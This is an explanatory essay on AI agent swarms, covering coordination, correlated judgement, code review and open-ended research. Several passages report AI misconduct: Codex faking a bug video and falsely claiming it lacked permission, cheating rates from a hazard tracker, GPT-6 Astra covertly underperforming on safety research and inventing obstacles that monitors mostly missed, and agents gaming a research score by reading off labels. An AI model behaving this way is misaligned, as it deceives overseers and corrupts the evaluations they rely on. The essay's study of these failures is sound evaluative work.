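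This test is harsher than an ordinary swarm, where the agents start from a common goal. It usefully separates coordination from ability, since one agent of the same model could do most of the tasks alone. It also suggests that Opus 4.8 behaved fairly sensibly in the game test, because an agent that handles shared code this badly may well do better to stay out of other agents' files.

Anthropic found that agents with incompatible goals sometimes obstructed one another before reaching a truce or giving up.

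### Searching for security holes

The swarm that searched open-source projects for security vulnerabilities had a task that suited it much better. All 45 agents received the same prompt and could choose where to look. They reviewed each other's findings on the forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new.

For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which independent agents each search a part of the code that they have been assigned. With Mythos Preview, the results were:

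| | Coordinating swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |
| Search area | Anywhere in the projects | Core directories only |

The swarm found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many per token. Roughly half of its findings were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had no chance of finding anything. Without those findings, the swarm found about 1.5 times as many per token, and this figure still counts the tokens it spent searching elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient within the core directories.

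Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches. The independent agents therefore found nine that the swarm missed, although they used a quarter of the tokens. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary, but it expects coordination to outperform independent search in future.

The swarm's agents still did valuable things that nobody had specified, such as deciding where to search, building their own tools and coming to specialise in different kinds of vulnerability. This is a limited form of judgement about scope, and it is evidence against any sweeping claim that swarms can't organise their own work. The model also mattered a lot, since a coordinating swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41.

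Vulnerabilities are easier to judge than games. An agent that suspects a fault can often write an input that triggers it and watch the program crash. The agents searching for vulnerabilities also didn't depend on each other's work, so if one overlooked a fault, it didn't affect the others' searches. In the game, a bad decision about how the player moves would affect every agent building a place for the player to move through. The count of 266 depends on the arbiter, which was itself an AI agent, but the arbiter had a much clearer question to answer than whether a game is fun.

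### Why more agents need not mean better judgement

A swarm that has no test for quality could vote on it. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if every voter is right more often than not and they all vote independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 45 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 91% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 9% of the time, so a large group with poor judgment does worse than one of its members would alone.

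Agents in a swarm don't vote independently either. Anthropic points out that two agents differ only in their model, harness and context (the text each has in front of it), and in a swarm these may be nearly the same. In an early version of the game test, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. In a writing workshop, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

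This can make a larger swarm worse than a smaller one. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents all arrived at the same strategy of repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much similar opinions are worth. Suppose *n* agents each rate a game's menu. Each rating is the menu's true quality plus an error, the errors all have the same variance σ², and any two agents' errors have the correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, all the agents make the same error. The average of the *n* ratings then has the variance

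$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The average of *m* independent ratings would have the variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 45 agents and a ρ of 0.6, the effective number is 45 / (1 + 44 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

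| Correlation ρ | 5 judges | 45 judges | 80 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The value of 0.6 is an illustration, since Anthropic didn't measure the correlation in its swarms. Measurements on other tasks are mostly lower. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. By the same calculation, ten people would be equivalent to between four and six independent judges.

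The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, which was no real improvement on the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items, which suggests that a swarm can't rely on a unanimous vote as proof of quality.

The formula applies only to opinions about the same question. Forty-five agents that search 45 different files can do far more than 1.6 agents, which helps explain why the vulnerability search went much better than the game. The formula also assumes the errors average out to zero. If every agent wrongly believes players enjoy crowded menus, the average rating will be wrong no matter how many agents contribute.

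Mixing models doesn't seem to help much. Kohli's nine judges were all different models, and pairs from the same family were only slightly more alike than pairs from different families. The most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from rival companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, worth 1.9 independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly more encouraging result, in which ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If these figures held for a swarm of 45, replacing near-copies with different models would raise its value only from about 2.6 independent judges to 3.9.

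Sometimes a majority vote rejects a right answer that some models in the group gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

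Assigned roles have a similar weakness if they only change an agent's instructions. In Kohli's test, rewording the prompt had almost no effect on the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that varying the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. In Anthropic's game test, separate teams for art and play testing made no clear difference to the result.

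Roles may work better when they give agents different evidence, as the tester's reports did for the planner in Yan and colleagues' harness. A tester that learns how long a real player spends stuck on the first screen would know something that the programmer doesn't. Anthropic also expects agents with different histories to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments. But none of these studies measured how closely agents agree when they judge a game or a large program. Kohli warns that the correlation could differ for code review, and didn't test prompts that give each judge a persona.

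### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents given different information also have to share it and act on it. Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong choice.

Suppose four agents are helping the sports club choose between two halls. All four know that the first hall is cheaper and closer to the station. One agent also knows that its roof leaks, another knows that the owner plans to sell it, and the other two each know of a different serious drawback. Together, these four drawbacks make the second hall clearly better, but an agent that considers only its own information may still prefer the first. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, define the task so that no agent can work out the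 right decision from its private information alone, but the group can if it pools everything.

Anthropic ran 400 trials per model with groups of four agents, on decisions such as hiring, investment and buying property. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of trials, and groups of the other Claude models in 17% to 36%. Those other groups did worse than a coin toss because the facts that all the agents shared favoured the wrong option. People in groups often don't mention what only they know, or they drop it once the others seem to agree.

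A swarm building a game could lose a correct criticism this way. One agent might try to play the game and find it unplayable, while the others have seen only code that passes its tests. If that agent doesn't insist, or the others trust the apparent consensus, the discovery makes no difference.

Anthropic concluded that performance on this task rises with a model's intelligence, though its figures show one model far ahead of a low-scoring group rather than a steady increase. But in earlier work, Li and colleagues tested 15 models from four families on 65 such tasks, and *Consilience* (2026) reports that neither a model's size nor its general reasoning ability reliably predicted success. Both findings may be right, because those models date from 2025 or before and the ability may have appeared only in newer ones.

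Agents can't solve the problem just by trusting each other more. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. Believing every lone dissenter would help an agent choose the hall but make it worse at avoiding the liar. Human institutions handle this with reputations and peer review, which make some dissenters more credible than others, but the agents in these swarms had no comparable record to consult.

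### Newer models and later tests

The game test was already somewhat out of date when Anthropic published it. It did not include Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models is dated 9 June, two months earlier, and Mythos 5 took part in several of the other experiments. The test also left out Opus 5, which followed in July, and all models from other companies. Mythos 5's result on the hidden-profile task is a good reason not to assume that it would have made an equally bad game.

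Nobody appears to have repeated the game test with these models. Later experiments with teams of agents mostly use tasks with a known answer or hidden tests, so they show whether coordination has improved but not whether taste has.

On such tasks, teams do well, especially if speed matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that a team of ten scored 93.6% on a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on ProgramBench, where agents receive a finished program and its documentation and must write new code that behaves the same way. Five agents reached 60% on the hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as one agent but used more tokens. A different arrangement, in which a lead agent could start helpers (subagents) at any time, achieved the highest final score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for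 Fable 5.1, published in September, reports nearly the same pattern, with a twofold gain in speed.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested whether subagents help three of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, build programs from scratch. On randomly chosen tasks, the models passed only 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests with subagents, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better.

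The gains were larger on hard tasks, but much of the improvement came from extra checking, which doesn't require a team. One task was to rebuild a tool for managing database structure. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests, while an agent with helpers reached 77%. Lyu and colleagues then told a single agent to try every part of the original program before writing anything and to check its own version against the results. With that instruction, it reached 75%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without the instruction or any helpers, and adding helpers raised its score by just 2 points.

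On these tasks, better models therefore need less help from other agents. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true more generally. But the method that worked for GPT-5.6 Sol relied on having the original program to check against. When Lyu and colleagues used a second benchmark that supplied only a written description, the gain from subagents was no longer concentrated on the hard tasks, possibly because the extra agents had nothing to check against. The fantasy game had neither an original program nor a detailed description.

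Agents may coordinate better with training. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that developers often coordinate agents by giving them fixed roles, and expects developers to train agents to coordinate instead. Anthropic doubts that this ability will emerge just from individual models becoming more intelligent. But training requires a way to score results, and whether two agents' code works together is much easier to score than whether people enjoy their game.

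## Can agents tell whether their own work is good?

The swarms that wrote fantasy games had nothing to compare their games with. Most software projects have tests and a maintainer, who looks after the code and decides which changes to merge. Maintainers check things that tests rarely cover, such as whether another programmer could understand the code. A careful maintainer would reject the sports club's duplicated export code even if it passed every test, because somebody would have to make every later repair twice. An agent that works unsupervised has to make that judgement itself.

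### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) showed that code can pass every test and still be far from ready to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The projects' programmers had already completed the tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average for each, and had written tests that the agent couldn't see.

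The agent passed all of a task's tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff closely read 15 of its pull requests, 11 that had failed the tests and four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They sorted the faults by type and compared the two groups.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
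| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

These percentages are very rough because the last column has only four pull requests. Still, the tests seem to have checked little beyond whether the main function worked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on a typical task.

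Both projects have hundreds of contributors and enforce strict rules about documentation and formatting. A script that the club's secretary uses twice a year doesn't need to follow such rules. METR also used a basic harness and did its own code review, without asking the projects' maintainers.

METR (2026) addressed that last weakness in a larger study the following March. Four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. It also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment,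 the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported bug, even though they had passed tests meant to check the fix. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. Maintainers' acceptance rate appeared to be rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers that trend weak evidence because it depends on which models are in the sample.

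The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by December 2026. METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do, because better prompts might remove many of the faults and a human programmer would normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. The agents had one attempt and no feedback. That makes the study a harsh test of how useful an agent is to a programmer, but a fair test of an agent left alone, since it wouldn't hear from a maintainer either.

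Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests for one particular change, and that these can reject a correct solution that works differently. This was uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 bug reports and found only one report where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

### What human reviewers catch and miss

Outside such experiments, maintainers accept agents' work more often. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, about two thirds of them from OpenAI's Codex, and found that projects had merged 71%. The unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automatic checks.

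The 71% isn't directly comparable with METR's figure, because people using agents on GitHub can pick jobs that suit the agents and ask for corrections before a merge. A refusal also doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 bug fixes by five agents and found 12 causes of refusal. Some fixes were incomplete or failed tests, but others were refused because of timing or how the project organised its work.

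Maintainers also merge changes that don't work as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code, which researchers can check by timing the program. Of 30 merged fixes, nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower. Nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests didn't cover.

Those tests were poor evidence that the fixes worked. A good test of a fix fails on the old code and passes on the new code, because a test that passes on both can't show that the fix made a difference. Suppose an agent claims to have sped up the club's export and adds a test that exports five members in under ten seconds. The old code could pass that test too. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests submitted with 17 of 28 merged fixes also passed on the old code. Across the larger set of agents' fixes, more than a third changed some test, but only one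 in nine included a test of speed.

Interviews with developers suggest how such changes get through review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the result. They found agents' code hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

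That shortcut fails in exactly the cases that *Merged, Not Measured* describes, where an agent supplies both a faulty repair and a test too weak to expose it. METR's maintainers couldn't take the shortcut. They knew the changes had passed a benchmark's tests but couldn't run any tests themselves, so they had to read the code, and they found bugs the tests had missed. METR also paid them and offered a bonus for thorough reviews, which few maintainers of free software can expect. Interviews can't show how many faults each kind of oversight catches, but a reviewer who reads the code has at least some chance of noticing faults the tests miss.

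The same maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged. People's judgments of quality are therefore fallible, and some of their disagreements with agents are about taste.

### Epoch AI gives agents its own jobs

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each of six models received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

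Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, averaging 65% each. They warn against taking this to mean that two thirds of the job is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the results if an employee had submitted it.

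One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why agents have difficulty judging their own work. In a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. The numbers were correct, so a script checking the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. To notice the mistake, Astra would have had to check whether its own set-up could explain the result.

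Fable 5.1's weakness was design. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but it drew a chart so crowded that the main point was hard to see. It was better at making basic charts, which it usually did acceptably on the first try. Epoch had already dropped that task from the test for this reason, and now partly automates it in its daily work.

Newer models narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee good work by an employer's standards.

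In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent told to "make this better". Suppose a member designed a plain but sensible sign-up page for the club's program. The agent writes a new page, compares the two and decides which to keep. If it favours its own work, it will sometimes replace the better page and report an improvement. Asking it to check again won't help if it makes the same comparison each time.

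An agent that relies on its first attempt has a related problem, because it never produces alternatives that might show that the first attempt is weak. A harness can make the agent produce several versions, but something still has to choose between them.

Epoch's study is small and uses the standard of one organisation with its own style. The Remote Labor Index, a much broader test, found lower success but rapid improvement. It measures how often human judges consider an agent's work on freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise may be due to better harnesses, which the testers introduced along with the newer models.

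### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic rates Claude's code more favourably. In June 2026 it reported that many of its staff thought the code had been worse than human code in late 2025 but was now roughly as good, and it expected Claude's code to be better within a year. These staff work with the code every day, and the company's engineers know how to get good results from the model. But their opinions don't come from a blind comparison like METR's, and Anthropic says its staff don't fully agree.

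Anthropic's other evidence comes from records of real sessions. Its employees correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than a year earlier, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

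That method depends partly on people, because the judge can learn from a user's complaint in the transcript that something went wrong. A fault that neither the user nor the judge notices counts as a success. Fewer corrections could also mean that employees trust Claude more and check its work less closely. But such a large rise in six months is hard to explain by reduced checking alone, so the models have probably become much better at this work.

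Anthropic now also uses Claude to check each proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on earlier changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service.

All of these bugs had slipped past skilled engineers, so catching a third of them is impressive. But it is weaker evidence that Claude could review code without people, because the figure excludes the bugs that people did catch, some of which Claude might have missed. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of false alarms, which matters because a reviewer could catch every bug by objecting to everything.

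Suppose 50 of 100 proposed changes are unfit to merge, and a reviewer of this strength catches a third of those without rejecting any good ones. It would stop about 17 changes and let 83 through, of which 33, or 40%, would be unfit. The real share could be quite different, because bugs that cause an outage aren't typical of unfit changes. Even so, an automated reviewer can be well worth having without being good enough to make the final decision.

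Claude may also find it harder to review its own code than other people's. The engineers whose mistakes the tool caught don't share Claude's blind spots, but a second copy of Claude may miss the same things as the first. Kohli's test of nine AI judges found strongly correlated errors even between different models.

The software engineer Dan Luu got better results from groups of agents when he used them to weed out false bug reports, as described in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Having independent agents check a report repeatedly removed many of the false ones, and giving the agents different personas, including a contrarian, worked better still at the same cost. Kohli found that rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but the tasks differ. Kohli's judges all read the same two sentences, while agents checking a bug report can run the program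 to see whether the bug appears, so they can come up with different evidence.

Anthropic would benefit from reliable automated review because Claude now writes code faster than the company's employees can read it, which has made human review a bottleneck. Luu doubts that programmers need human review. Centaur, a chip designer where Luu once worked, didn't review code by default and still shipped fewer than one serious customer-visible bug a year. It relied on about 1,000 computers that generated and ran new tests around the clock, many with random inputs.

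Centaur also employed about 20 test engineers, roughly one for each designer. They decided in advance what the tests should vary and what counted as a failure. Luu finds that agents are still bad at making these decisions. When Luu asks a model to write a program that generates random tests, the program often finds serious bugs within minutes but leaves out basic cases that a person would include even in a hurry. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, says that models' tests are just "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review."

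### Quality over many rounds of edits

A swarm told to improve a program will change it hundreds or thousands of times, so small faults have time to build up. How far they do depends on how fast the agents add them and how fast they find and repair them. Let $F_t$ be the number of faults after change *t*. If each change adds *a* new faults on average and removes a fraction *r* of the existing ones, then

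$$F_{t+1} = (1 - r)\,F_t + a.$$

The number of faults levels off at *a*/*r*, where the agents add faults as fast as they remove them. Suppose that every second change adds a fault, so *a* is 0.5, and that each change removes 5% of the existing faults, so *r* is 0.05. The program ends up with about 10 faults, however long the agents work. If the agents can't recognise a certain kind of fault, *r* is 0 for that kind, and those faults keep accumulating. If the agents add them at the same rate of 0.5 per change, the program has 500 of them after 1,000 changes.

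Real faults are less regular than the model assumes, and some make others more likely. But the model helps explain why a swarm can improve a program in one respect while damaging it in another. The swarm eventually repairs wrong output that a test detects, but duplicate code and a confusing layout may never be detected, so they accumulate.

The earlier projects fit this pattern. Anthropic's C compiler and the game *Fusepoint* both had checks for old bugs coming back, but Cursor's browser had no comparable check on its structure and ended up very hard to maintain.

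Luu reached a similar conclusion from using agents to make the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of pull requests a day. At that pace, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade." Luu tried various ways of having agents meet and adjust the process themselves, which helped, but as of June 2026 Luu hadn't managed to build a loop that kept improving software without outside feedback, such as occasional advice from a person or reports from users.

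In one of Luu's systems, an agent reads a customer's support ticket, writes a fix and tries to extend the tests to catch the bug if it comes back. An employee reviews each fix, and so far nobody has found a fix for a bug that didn't exist. In the model, the tickets raise *r* for faults that the agents wouldn't have found by themselves. The customers are doing some of the quality control, but only for faults that annoy them enough to write in. Confusingly organized code won't produce any tickets until it causes something else to break.

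These observations come from a handful of projects, none of which followed the same program through hundreds of edits under controlled conditions. They don't show that decline is inevitable. A better model adds fewer faults and recognises more kinds of them, and either change lowers the number of faults at which a program settles.

### Honest mistakes and false reports

An agent may call bad work good because it lacks the ability to see what's wrong. It may also report success despite clear evidence of a fault, which is dishonest, at least in the practical sense that the report contradicts what the agent has already found. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own experiment looks like a lack of ability.

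An episode from 2025 that Luu describes looks more like dishonesty. Luu asked Codex which change had introduced a bug. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said that it had confirmed this with a test. Luu asked for a video. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing afterwards, but when Luu tried both versions by hand, the bug didn't behave that way. Codex had built an artificial browser set-up that produced a fake version of the bug. It had also falsely said that it lacked permission to record the real program.

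Cheating rates now vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) and counted how often they cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but it scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 in Epoch's test of real work. A model can therefore be strong in honesty and weaker in judging quality.

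Even low rates of cheating add up in a swarm. If 45 agents each had one opportunity to cheat and acted independently, the chance that at least one cheated would be 30% at a rate of 0.8% and 85% at a rate of 4.1%. These figures are only a guide, because ordinary work may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios and copies of one model don't act independently. One false report can still do a lot of harm if other agents build on it.

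An agent can also be dishonest by doing less than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, describing the work either as safety research or as research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no difference.

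The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved activities such as training models to escape monitoring, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

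OpenAI detected the problem by comparing two versions of the same task. Someone who saw only one result, in which the agent completed 10% of the items and explained what had stopped it from finishing, would probably conclude that the work was too hard for it. Researchers may therefore be recording some covert underperformance as a lack of ability. METR's and Epoch's results show no sign of this, but neither study was designed to look for it.

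An agent's approval of its own work is unreliable if the agent can't judge quality or misreports what it finds, and these faults need different remedies. An agent that can't recognise a crowded chart or a badly organised program would sincerely describe the work as good, so making its reports more honest won't help. It needs better judgement or outside evidence, such as a record of where real users got stuck. Better judgement won't fix an agent that misreports what it has found, and could make the false report more convincing. Its work needs a check that it can't influence, like a held-out test or a person repeating the experiment.

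A second agent can provide some of this, but only if it looks at the work itself. An agent that reviewed Luu's video would have approved it. The club's secretary would catch a failed repair by opening the exported spreadsheet and looking for the O'Briens, whether the agent had overlooked the failure or hidden it. But somebody would have to read the program to find the second copy of the export code, because it doesn't show up in the spreadsheet.

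## Can agents decide what is worth doing and when to stop?

An agent could judge its finished work perfectly and still spend a week on something nobody needed. How much it has to judge what is worth doing and when to stop depends on what people have already decided. Agents now beat skilled people at some tasks where people have set both the goal and how success is measured, and they do well when people set the goal and leave the method open. There is much less evidence that agents can choose the goal themselves.

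### Making code run faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

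A 52-fold speedup would cut a one-hour job to about 70 seconds. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster. Comparing results on the same code is more informative, and there the models went from slightly below a skilled person to far above one in under a year.

The test requires almost no scope judgement. Anthropic has already decided that speed matters, the checks rule out changes that break the code, and each attempt's running time determines its rank. Stopping at the wrong time does little harm, because an agent that continues for too long wastes some computing time but keeps its fastest version. When an agent improves the sports club's program, however, every needless change stays until somebody removes it.

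### Reaching a goal by any method

In the most open-ended coding sessions at Anthropic, the engineer has a problem but doesn't know what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

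Claude had to use judgement about method to choose which settings to suspect and in what order. But it didn't have to decide whether the crashes mattered, and it could tell it was finished when the jobs stopped crashing.

Agents had even more freedom in a project on AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are, and researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weak one. The labels are often wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to end up better than the weak one.

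Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small, freely available models, which had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here *P* is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak one, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's own performance, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

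Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. They worked for 800 hours in total, more than two people could work in a week, but the gap between the results is still very large.

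People had chosen the problem, built the datasets and decided how to score the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because it has a single objective measure of success. The team also gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

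More detailed guidance was harmful because the agents rushed into full-scale training when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps. Without prescribed steps, they ran small experiments first and moved to large ones only if the results supported the idea. So the agents were good at deciding which ideas justified large experiments, but they needed a little human direction to keep them from all exploring the same few ideas.

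The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a coding task, an agent was supposed to use the weak model's help to train the strong model to recognise correct programs, but it ran the programs and read off the answers instead. Other agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but they caught and disqualified such entries after the run, which is a form of human supervision.

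The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. The best scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset, where it still doubled the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on coding. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance.

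Wen and colleagues trace this failure to one part of the method. The method corrects the weak model's labels using the strong model's initial predictions of which reply people would prefer, and on the production data those predictions carried too little signal to help. The researchers tried only one simple way of obtaining them, so a better one might work. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. The agents had optimised the score they were given, which didn't measure usefulness on a production model.

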